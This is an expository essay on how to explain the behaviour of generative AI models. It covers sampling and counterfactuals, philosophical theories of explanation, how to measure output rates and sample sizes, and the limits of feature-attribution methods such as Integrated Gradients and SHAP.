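# What counts as a satisfactory explanation of a generative model's behaviour

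## How generators differ from classifiers, and what explanations are for

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other content, usually in many steps, by sampling from probabilities it has learned. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use models that generate text, and image tools such as DALL-E use models that generate pictures. Explaining such a model's behaviour means answering a question about it, usually a "why" question, such as why a chatbot refused a particular request or why it invents references in some fields and not in others.

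People want explanations for different purposes. Schneider's *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) points out that users have to check whether an output is true and know how to change the prompt (the text they give the model) to get a better one. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) focuses more on safety, and calls for explanations that let someone predict what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried. An explanation can serve one of these purposes and be useless for another. Researchers also developed many of the familiar explanation methods for classifiers, which are simpler than generators in a way that matters for explanation.

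### One label or many tokens

A classifier takes one input and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, uses the example of animal photographs with labels such as "cat" and "dog". Someone who asks why the system answered "cat" has one input, one set of scores and a short list of alternative answers. Feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to an output, suits this kind of question.

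At any single step, a language model is similar to a classifier. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines it as a system that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It can even be used as an ordinary classifier, by giving it the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". It becomes a generator when a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

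In the textbook's worked example the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The probabilities for the next token are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Suppose the draw gives "all". The model runs again on "So long and thanks for all", and now "the" has 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. The probability of getting "all the" is the product of the two steps:

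P(all, the | prompt) = P(all | prompt) × P(the | prompt, all) = 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34

The continuation "all your" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.17, or about 0.07. Doing this for every possible complete text gives the output distribution, which is the set of all outputs a model could give to one prompt, each with its probability.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of a hundred tokens had a probability of 0.77, the whole text would have a probability of four or five in a trillion. Practically every long text is improbable, so the improbability of a particular answer is no sign that anything odd happened. Each token is also fed back into the model and affects the probabilities for the next one, so a question about the fortieth word of an answer is partly a question about the thirty-nine before it.

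The drawing itself happens outside the network. What the network produces is a raw score u for each token, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

The operator chooses τ, called the temperature. With the example's scores, Jurafsky and Martin give "all" a probability of 0.44 when τ is 1, 0.95 when τ is 0.1, and 0.27 when τ is 10, although nothing inside the network has changed. The operator can also skip the draw and always take the top token, so that the same prompt gives the same text every time. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate the model, which returns probabilities, from the system around it, which samples and may also run searches or call other models. An account of the model alone can explain why "all" was likelier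 than "the", but not why the draw came out as it did.

Many image generators work in another way. A diffusion model, in the standard method that Schneider describes, learns from pictures that a program has gradually ruined. At each step t the program shrinks the picture's values slightly and adds a little random noise ε, in an amount set by a small number βₜ:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

When noise is added to a picture step by step, eventually only noise remains. The network learns to reverse this process. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove some of it at each step, with an encoded version of the user's prompt as an extra input to steer the result. Each step revises the whole picture, so no part is final until the last step. An explanation of a sixth finger on a generated hand therefore has to cover a stretch of the process, whereas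 a word in a generated text is chosen at a definite moment.

### Weights, activations and interventions

Both kinds of generator are neural networks, which are large webs of small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, and passes on a result, called an activation. A new prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

Training sets the weights. In the main stage for a language model, a program runs the network over text and, at each position, compares its probabilities with the token that comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token. If that token was "all", at 0.44, the penalty is 0.82; at 0.9 it would have been 0.11. The program then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the penalty, and adjusts all the weights slightly that way. This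 procedure, called gradient descent, continues for trillions of tokens. Later stages use instructions with good responses, pairs of responses of which people preferred one, and problems with checkable answers. Kästner and Crook stress that people design little of the result. Engineers choose the number of layers, the connections and the learning rule, but the organisation that produces the model's behaviour emerges during training.

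An intervention is a deliberate change to the prompt or the activations to see how the output changes. An experimenter might delete a sentence from the prompt and run the model again, or overwrite the activations of some units partway through and let the rest of the computation proceed. Since everything else can stay the same, any difference in the output probabilities comes from the change. Changing activations requires access to the network itself, and although some developers publish their weights, others offer only a website or a paid connection. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that outsiders can study only the behaviour of many leading systems.

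### What philosophers have meant by an explanation

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s over what separates an explanation from a correct description. No theory has won general agreement, as Räz says, but several competing theories reappear, often unnamed, in work on generative models.

Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature, so that anyone who knew the premises would have expected the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of deducing Mars's future position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. The best-known objection is that some deductions of this kind don't explain their conclusions. We can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and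 the angle of the sun, and that seems to explain the shadow. But we can also derive the pole's height from the shadow and the angle, even though the shadow doesn't explain the height.

Where the laws give only probabilities, Hempel required the premises to make the event highly probable. This is awkward for generators, since almost no long text would then have an explanation. Wesley Salmon dropped the requirement. For him, an explanation gives the factors that change an event's probability, along with the correct probabilities, and it works equally well for likely and unlikely events. Salmon accepted the strange result that the same facts would explain "all" if a model produced "all" and "the" if it produced "the". We can avoid this result by holding that a theory of chance explains only the probabilities, not single outcomes. This seems more natural for sampled text, because we can't learn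 anything more about the network from the random draw.

On James Woodward's account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability distribution. A good explanation answers what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates this with the electric field around a charged wire. The explanation shows how the field would differ if the wire carried more charge or had another shape. It leaves out the wire's colour because repainting the wire would not change the field. The account also distinguishes cause from effect. A longer flagpole casts a longer shadow, but moving a lamp to stretch the shadow does not lengthen the pole. Such causal claims hold only over a range of conditions. The law relating a spring's pull to its extension fails once someone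 stretches the spring too far, and a claim about how a prompt affects a model may fail just as abruptly on other kinds of prompt.

Other philosophers ask for a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system, how they are organised, and the steps by which they produce the effect. A clinical trial can establish that a drug cures people without revealing how. For a network, a mechanism would be an algorithm and where in the network it runs. Kästner and Crook illustrate what a mechanism can add using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture does not explain why the writing outweighed the fruit. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to predict. Philosophers disagree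 about how much detail a mechanism needs. Carl Craver regards an account that omits relevant detail as a mere sketch, while his critics think omitting detail can improve an explanation.

The idea of explanation as unification supports that second opinion. Philip Kitcher held that science explains by using the same few patterns of argument to derive many phenomena. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express a similar idea in terms of compression. One equation and the starting conditions can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. They caution, however, that a zip file also compresses data without helping anyone understand it.

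Bas van Fraassen shifted attention to the person asking the question. *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen 1980) describes a guest on a terrace who complains of a tower's long shadow. The guest is first told that the shadow is long because of the tower's height, and later that the builder chose the height to cast a shadow of exactly that length, so the shadow helps explain the height. On this view, an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", and the context determines both the alternatives and the kind of answer wanted. For example, "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean "when the one beside it is straight" or "when it was straight yesterday". Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limit on what may count as relevant, so the positions of the stars could explain the date of someone's death. This is a good objection, but it doesn't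 refute the point about alternatives. A theorist of any school can agree that what needs explaining depends on the questioner's interests and still hold that the answer must be judged against the facts.

### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr (1982) argued that a single system can need several explanations at once, using a cash register as an example. At the level of the goal, an explanation covers what the machine computes and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, neither does paying for them in two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. At the level of the algorithm, an explanation covers how the machine represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them. For instance, it might use decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying when a column exceeds nine.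 At the level of implementation, an explanation covers the wires and transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm with very different equipment. The levels are only loosely connected, and Marr warned that even an accurate explanation misses the point if it is at the wrong level.

Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 (a model from 2023) was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. They explain this difference at the level of the goal, without referring to any unit or activation. Training rewarded the prediction of likely text, and 30 presumably occurs in text more often than 29, so the model does better when the correct answer is a common one.

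### Complete information and no explanation

Anyone who downloads a model with published weights can recompute every activation and change any number at any point in the computation. With the same prompt and random numbers, they can reproduce a run token for token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body. By Hempel's standard, the explanation might even seem complete, because if we treat the network's arithmetic as a law, the weights and the prompt imply the output probabilities exactly.

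Hardly anyone accepts this as an explanation. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand the code perfectly well. But the trained network has millions of weights, and neither the two researchers nor anyone they knew felt able to say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at those weights. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) expresses cautious hope that there should be some description of a trained network shorter than a list of all its weights and activity, though it may not satisfy us.

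Marr had already made the comparison with a bottle of gas, whose temperature and pressure nobody describes with one equation per particle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if we could trace every molecule as a gas expands, we would still miss the fact that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same final pressure. A complete record of one run of a language model has the same gap. It contains every multiplication that led to the 0.44 for "all", but it doesn't show which of them mattered or what would have happened with a differently worded prompt. We can run the model on the other wording to see what happens, but that record won't show which multiplications mattered either.

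## Stating exactly what is to be explained

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications, and the model rejects one candidate after writing a page of reasoning that ends in "no". Someone who asks why may want an explanation of the final word, a claim in the reasoning, this one rejection, or how the model treats similar candidates in general. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be irrelevant to another. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model with published weights, on this task, running each of a set of prompts 100 times. The model gave inconsistent answers on eight of the prompts, and across those eight it recommended an interview in 46% of runs on average. A recruiter who ran one of those prompts only once would have seen a definite answer and had no way to tell that the next run might reverse it.

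### Six possible targets

The target of explanation is the exact thing to be explained. For generated text there are at least six candidates:

| Target | Question in the screening example | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Why "no" at the end, given the reasoning before it? | Finding what the network responds to at one step |
| A passage | Why does the reasoning call the candidate overqualified? | Tracing a false or odd statement to its source |
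| One finished output | Why did this run end in a rejection? | Complaints and incident reports |
| The output distribution for a prompt | Why do these answers come up in these proportions? | Revising a prompt, checking variety |
| The rate of a behaviour | Why does this résumé fail in 54% of runs? | Comparing prompts or models, estimating risk |
| A tendency across prompts | Why does the model reject overqualified people? | Audits, predictions about new cases |

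Readers can easily mistake an explanation of one token for an explanation of the whole answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Feature attribution gives much of the credit for "noir" to the model's own earlier words, "Le chien est", because they help to predict the next word. Someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from needs the answer "black". The same method gives that answer if the analyst allows only the prompt's words to receive credit.

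This confusion can mislead someone debugging a summary that contains a false fact. The scores for the false word may fall mostly on the summary's own preceding words, so the person may conclude that the source document played no part. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. In a test on 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the credit and the question 25%, even though the model produced those tokens in response to the question. Nguyen wants every set of scores to come with a five-part specification of what it explains. Explaining a whole passage carries a different risk, because the passage's score adds up the log-probabilities of all its tokens. If one date is wrong, the effect on the date can be obscured by the effects on forty ordinary words.

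Whether to explain one output or the whole distribution depends on what the explanation is for. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers, ten of them doctoral students, about when it matters that a model produces a distribution of responses. The interviewees found single outputs misleading. One complained that an output from model A could just as well have come from model B, which makes it hard to tell whether a change of prompt or model had any effect. Another, before she had programmatic access to the model, had two people enter prompts by hand hundreds of times to look for rare responses. Samples of five to ten were more common.

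The researchers differed on whether they wanted variety in a model's output. Those who used a model to write artificial data, such as film reviews, had a serious problem if the reviews came out too alike. One was building a panel of simulated scientific experts and saw no point in having several who all gave the same advice. People building systems for the public wanted the same content each time, though they didn't mind different wording. They also cared about outliers, since a rare output can matter most for safety. The interviews covered only thirteen people, found through personal referrals, so we can't infer how common these needs are. But they do show that the typical output, the spread and the rare failure are separate things to explain, and that an account of the typical output may leave out the rare failure.

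### Why this rather than that

Even a question about one token is incomplete until we specify the alternative, as van Fraassen argued about explanations in general. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) brought this idea to language models. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attribution usually gives most credit to "from", which correctly explains why the next word is a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit. The important word is "dog" if the alternative is "crying", and "stop" if the alternative is "walking", because "stop" suggests that the dog is doing something unwelcome.

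Yin and Neubig call the actual token the target and the alternative the foil. One of their methods erases an input word and compares the effects on the two. Let q(t) and q(f) be the model's scores for target and foil with the full input, and q₋ᵢ(t) and q₋ᵢ(f) the scores after erasing word i. The contrastive score of word i is:

S(i) = [q(t) − q₋ᵢ(t)] − [q(f) − q₋ᵢ(f)]

If erasing "from" lowers the scores for "barking" and "crying" by 3 each, "from" gets 0. If erasing "dog" lowers the score for "barking" by 2 and the score for "crying" by 0.5, "dog" gets 1.5.

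To test the method, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which a rule of grammar decides between two words. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". On GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive scores identified the deciding word better overall than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage was mostly larger when the deciding word was further away. Contrastive scores also helped people guess which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. The guessing result seems to me more useful evidence, because the grammar test assumes that the model relies on the deciding word. If a model predicted "themselves" from some other cue, an accurate explanation would fail the grammar test.

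For a finished text, the foil is usually a set of texts. Someone who asks "Why a rejection rather than an offer of an interview?" is comparing all the outputs that reject the candidate with all those that don't. People also compare prompts, as when a rejected candidate asks whether a different name would have led to a "yes".

### What the model would have produced otherwise

The candidate's question is about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose prompts A and B contain the same résumé under different names, and the model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 on A and 0.5 on B. Given that it answered "yes" on A, what is the chance that it would have answered "no" on B?

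*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) defends the simplest answer, which is to run the model on B with a fresh draw. The chance of "no" is then 0.5, regardless of the "yes" under A. Anyone with access to a chatbot can estimate this number by running B repeatedly.

The other approach keeps the luck of the original run. Imagine that the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" if the number is below the probability of "yes". Since A gave "yes", the number was somewhere below 0.7. The same number gives "no" under B only if it lies between 0.5 and 0.7:

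P(no under B | yes under A) = (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.7 = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this for a full vocabulary. At each step, their program draws a random number u for every token from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and picks the token with the largest value of log p + u. This selects each token with probability exactly p, and with two tokens it also gives the 0.29 above. In their example, a model names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. When they change "blue" to "purple" and reuse the stored draws, the text continues "It is the color of lavender." With fresh draws, the model instead thanks the user and asks for their favourite.

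A good argument for reusing the draw is that a second run of A itself would give "no" 30% of the time, so much of the fresh-draw figure of 0.5 has nothing to do with the name. If B also gave "yes" a probability of 0.7, the chance of "no" would still be 0.3 with a fresh draw, but zero with the reused one. Beckers describes an extreme case with a thousand equally likely outputs under both prompts, where reusing the draw always returns the original output and a fresh draw returns it one time in a thousand. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations, has the same problem in practice, because changing one concept in a prompt often produces an entirely new story. For systems that act on a user's behalf, *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) replays a run with the original draws to show what the system would have done on a different request.

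The two probabilities don't determine the 0.29. Suppose the sampler checks "no" first under B, so that any number below 0.5 gives "no". B still gives "yes" half the time, but the chance that B gives "no" where A gave "yes" is now 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Other samplers would give anything in between. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that two causal models can predict the same results for every intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a particular case. The paper uses the Gumbel method for its simplicity and its long use in research on human choice.

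Chatzi and colleagues add a requirement called counterfactual stability, which rules out 0.71. The token the model produced should change to another only if its probability has fallen relative to the other's. If "A" goes from 0.6 to 0.7 and "B" from 0.4 to 0.3, an output of "A" has to stay "A". With only "yes" and "no", the requirement fixes the answer at 0.29, but with three or more options it allows several answers. Beckers gives a case in which the Gumbel method assigns one option 0.65 and a fresh draw assigns it 0.6, and nothing in the observed output justifies the difference.

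Beckers also objects that reuse favours outputs close to the original. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) likewise notes that reuse always raises the probability of the token that actually appeared; in our example, "yes" under B goes from 0.5 to 0.71. This makes it harder to find changes to a prompt that would have changed the answer, which many explanations are meant to identify. Beckers proposes excluding the outcomes that stability forbids and drawing afresh from the rest. But in our example, this makes "no" too frequent under B. A "yes" under A leaves both answers possible under B, while a "no" under A forces a "no". Averaged over A's outputs, the probability of "no" under B is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 65%, when it should be 50%.

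It is usually better to report the two rates, 0.7 and 0.5, which hold regardless of the sampler. Anyone who makes a claim about a single run should say how they treated the draw. If sampling is off, there is no dispute, because rerunning the model is the same as replaying it.

### Whether the draw has an explanation

We learn nothing more about the network from a random draw, but we can usually explain how the computer produced it. Ordinary computers generate their "random" numbers with a fixed formula from a starting value, called a seed, which may come from the clock. If we learn that the number was 0.63, we know that A had to give "yes" and B would have given "no".

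On Woodward's account the seed is a real cause, since changing it can change the output, but it makes a poor explanation. Beckers imagines a model that takes its seed from the time of day and runs on a Tuesday. Given a different prompt, it would have produced one output that day and another on Wednesday. The relation between seed and output has no pattern that anyone could apply to another case. An engineer needs the seed to reproduce a fault, but the candidate can't learn from it how the model assesses résumés. If the model used a physical source of true randomness, there would be no seed to cite, and even this explanation would be unavailable. Judea Pearl's standard theory of counterfactuals assumes that all chance comes from unknown causes that determine the outcome. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) shows that a theory of counterfactuals doesn't need that assumption.

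An explanation of a draw can therefore reasonably stop at its probability, but the draw's consequences can be explained further, because an early draw can decide the outcome. Macar and colleagues measured such effects in the hiring task. They generated 500 outputs for each combination of résumé and name, restarted the model from every sentence, and compared the share of "yes" answers before and after each kind of sentence. Remarks that an earlier job was "more senior" strongly favoured rejection. An account of one rejection could say that the model happened to write such a remark, that the chance of an interview then fell, and by how much. Measuring that fall for a single output would require restarting the model many times from the same point. In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues used 100 restarts per sentence.

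### Which outputs count as the same

Before anyone can measure a rate, they have to decide which outputs to count together. When Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess, it consistently named Zeus at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the phrasing changed. These outputs vary only if different phrasings of the same answer are counted separately. One of their interviewees kept getting stories with different plots about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and asked, "Is that similar?" The researchers had no agreed unit of variation for text, and judged by reading.

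When a task has a definite answer, it is easy to write a rule for whether two outputs count as the same. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats two solutions to a mathematical problem as the same if their final answers are equal, however different the reasoning. That rule works for measuring accuracy but not for studying how the model reasons. For open-ended requests, *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the test collection NoveltyBench counts two outputs as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Medical answers are harder to group, and *Calibrated?* (2026) calls the grouping of open-ended answers "inherently underdetermined" because several groupings can be valid at different levels of detail.

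The choice of grouping can change the result a great deal. If 40 of 100 answers recommend one drug, 30 recommend a close relative of it and 30 recommend surgery, the most common answer has a rate of 40% or 70%, depending on whether the two drugs count as one. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, therefore treat the grouping as a part of the measurement that needs its own validation. They compare prompts by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two prompts' probabilities for each group. For prompts A and B above, it is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Merging groups can reduce this distance but never increase it, so a coarse grouping can hide a real effect of the prompt.

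Researchers often leave the counting to another model, which makes mistakes of its own. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for the rate such a judge reports:

reported rate = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here θ is the true rate of the behaviour, q₁ is the share of outputs with the behaviour that the judge flags, and q₀ is the share of outputs without it that the judge leaves unflagged. If the behaviour occurs in 5% of outputs and q₁ and q₀ are both 90%, the judge flags 14% of outputs. Sampling more outputs makes the 14% more precise but doesn't correct the error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the formula for θ to recover the 5%, which requires estimates of q₁ and q₀ from outputs with known correct labels.

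### How many samples a rate needs

Once the grouping is settled, a rate p measured from n independent samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true rate of one half, 30 samples give √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 percentage points, so measured rates between roughly 32% and 68% (two standard errors either side) are unsurprising. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations with edited prompts, uses 30 responses per rate for evaluation and 10 for training data. With 10 responses, the error at a true rate of one half is about 16 points.

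Comparing two prompts requires more runs. With 30 runs each of prompts A and B, the standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points, and a standard significance test would miss a true gap of 20 points more than half the time. Detecting that gap four times in five takes about 90 runs of each prompt.

The usual 95% interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for rare behaviours. If none of 30 outputs contains a threat, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never produce one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show by simulation that these intervals are also too narrow more generally. Even with 100 samples, only 92.5% of the 95% intervals contained the true value. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For zero cases in 30, the Wilson interval runs up to about 11%.

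A tendency across prompts has a further source of error, because prompts differ from one another. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) separates the two for coding problems. With N prompts and R runs of each, the variance of the average rate is:

(σ² + w/R) / N

where σ² is the variance of the true rates between prompts and w is the average variance between runs of one prompt. Suppose a model recommends interviews at an average rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 points between résumés. Then σ² is 0.09 and w is 0.16. Thirty runs on each of ten résumés give a standard error of 9.8 points, and running those ten forever would only bring it down to 9.5. One run on each of 300 résumés costs the same 300 runs and gives 2.9 points. But if the company cares only about its ten actual applicants, the differences between their résumés are not sampling error at all, and the original 300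 runs give their average rate with a standard error of 2.3 points.

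## Scoring the input by its contribution to the output

Feature attribution might give a score of 0.8 to a candidate's twenty years of experience and −0.1 to their degree. Whether these scores show what the model relied on depends on how the method calculates them and, for a generative model, on which parts of the text the analyst chooses to score.

### Integrated Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as one input number changes slightly. For a model that only adds up weighted inputs, the gradient for each input is its weight, and multiplying that weight by the input's value gives the input's contribution. Neural networks are harder to score this way because their outputs have flat stretches. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to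 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though the output depends only on x.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over a path. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, an input that is supposed to carry no information, such as a black picture. A program then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, calculates the gradients along the way, and multiplies each feature's average gradient by the distance the feature has moved:

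IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance from the baseline, 2, gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

With several features, the scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, can be used to check the calculation. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path. If the scores miss the total by more than a few percent, the analyst should use more points.

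For text, the network first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The usual baseline is a list of zeros, which doesn't match the embedding of any word. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The formula gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, so if the baseline for an image is black, the black pixels of a black cat always score zero.

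Completeness doesn't determine the scores. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, both with a baseline of zero and with actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is smaller all along the path. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, instead switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each input half. Both answers add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either is "somewhat subjective". They do prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, every proof of this kind fixes the class of methods in advance.

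### Maps that survive a ruined model

For pictures, people usually display the scores as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most. When a map looks odd, it is hard to know whether the method or the model is at fault. A sensible-looking map can be just as misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by ruining the model and checking whether the map changed.

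"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested methods that map how much each pixel contributes to a model's output by replacing the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers. This was done in 17 stages, starting at the output end, until nothing the model had learned remained. The maps from Guided Backpropagation did not change, so they could not have been showing anything the model had learned. The maps from plain gradients did change. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages, although the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost immediately.

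The bird remains visible because the formula multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline, which is the picture itself when the baseline is black. A picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers still looks like a bird. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar images from an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model.

A second test used networks trained to memorise shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet their Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shapes of the handwritten digits, so someone judging by eye could have taken the maps for good explanations.

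*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the data. With pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, even Guided Backpropagation gave different maps for trained and random models. This makes sense because when a picture contains only one object, a good map and a meaningless one may both highlight it. A method that fails the test on one dataset may still be useful on others, but the failure is a good reason not to trust its maps on that kind of data.

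### Why complete scores can be uninformative

A large positive score for income doesn't imply that earning more would help a loan applicant, though the applicant will probably read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

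Two models that score applicants on income alone show the problem. Suppose the baseline income is zero and the applicant earns $40,000. Model A gives an approval score of 0.1 at zero income, rises steadily to 0.6 at $40,000 and keeps rising. Model B also starts at 0.1, but it peaks at 0.7 at $35,000, falls back to 0.6 at $40,000 and keeps falling. By completeness, income gets an attribution of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in both models, but a higher income would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B.

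Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the actual input and any attribution score, some model has both. This is because completeness ties the score to the baseline, and a flexible model can behave in any way between the baseline and the neighbourhood of that input.

The theorem states this in terms of a test that uses the score to choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when that is true, each taken for the worst possible model. The result is:

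specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The theorem's two main conditions are that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the person is asking about, and that the possible models include ones that can bend as model B does, which ordinary neural networks can. The problem disappears if the model is known to be linear. The plain gradient also gives the right answer for small enough changes.

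The theorem is about the worst case, so it leaves open whether the scores fail on networks trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether each method could identify if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler local methods, including the gradient, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. The results show that the failure isn't confined to specially constructed examples, but because the networks were small classifiers, we can't infer how often the scores mislead people about language models.

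A score near zero can also mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero SHAP-style scores to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's measured benefit. The scores alone can't support that conclusion, because an effect in one part of the path can cancel an effect in another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for correlated features. Equally good models can rank two such features in opposite orders, so no single ranking is right for all the models.

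Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the input and running the model again instead. A general guarantee takes many runs. To find out whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%, they need about 20,000 runs to catch over 90% of cases, and they must assume a limit on how fast the output can change. A question about one specific change takes far fewer. A job candidate who wants to know whether another name would have helped needs only the rate of "yes" under each name.

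### The choices that generation adds

So far there has been one output number and a fixed list of features. With a generator, the analyst has to choose both. Nguyen calls the five-part specification of these choices an Attribution Contract. It names the score, meaning the number that the method divides up, and the output that this number describes. It also lists what the analyst holds fixed, the process that generated the output, and the features that are eligible for credit. For the translation of "The dog is black", three possible contracts are:

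| Choice | What helped predict "noir"? | Which prompt words account for "noir"? | Which prompt words account for the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | Sum of the log-probabilities of all the French words |
| Held fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Output | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Process | One token at a time | One token at a time | One token at a time |
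| Eligible features | The prompt and "Le chien est" | The prompt | The prompt |

When "Le chien est" is held fixed, the network still receives those words, with their embeddings at their real values, while the prompt's embeddings move up from zero. The scores then add up to what the prompt contributes given "Le chien est", and "black" has most of the total.

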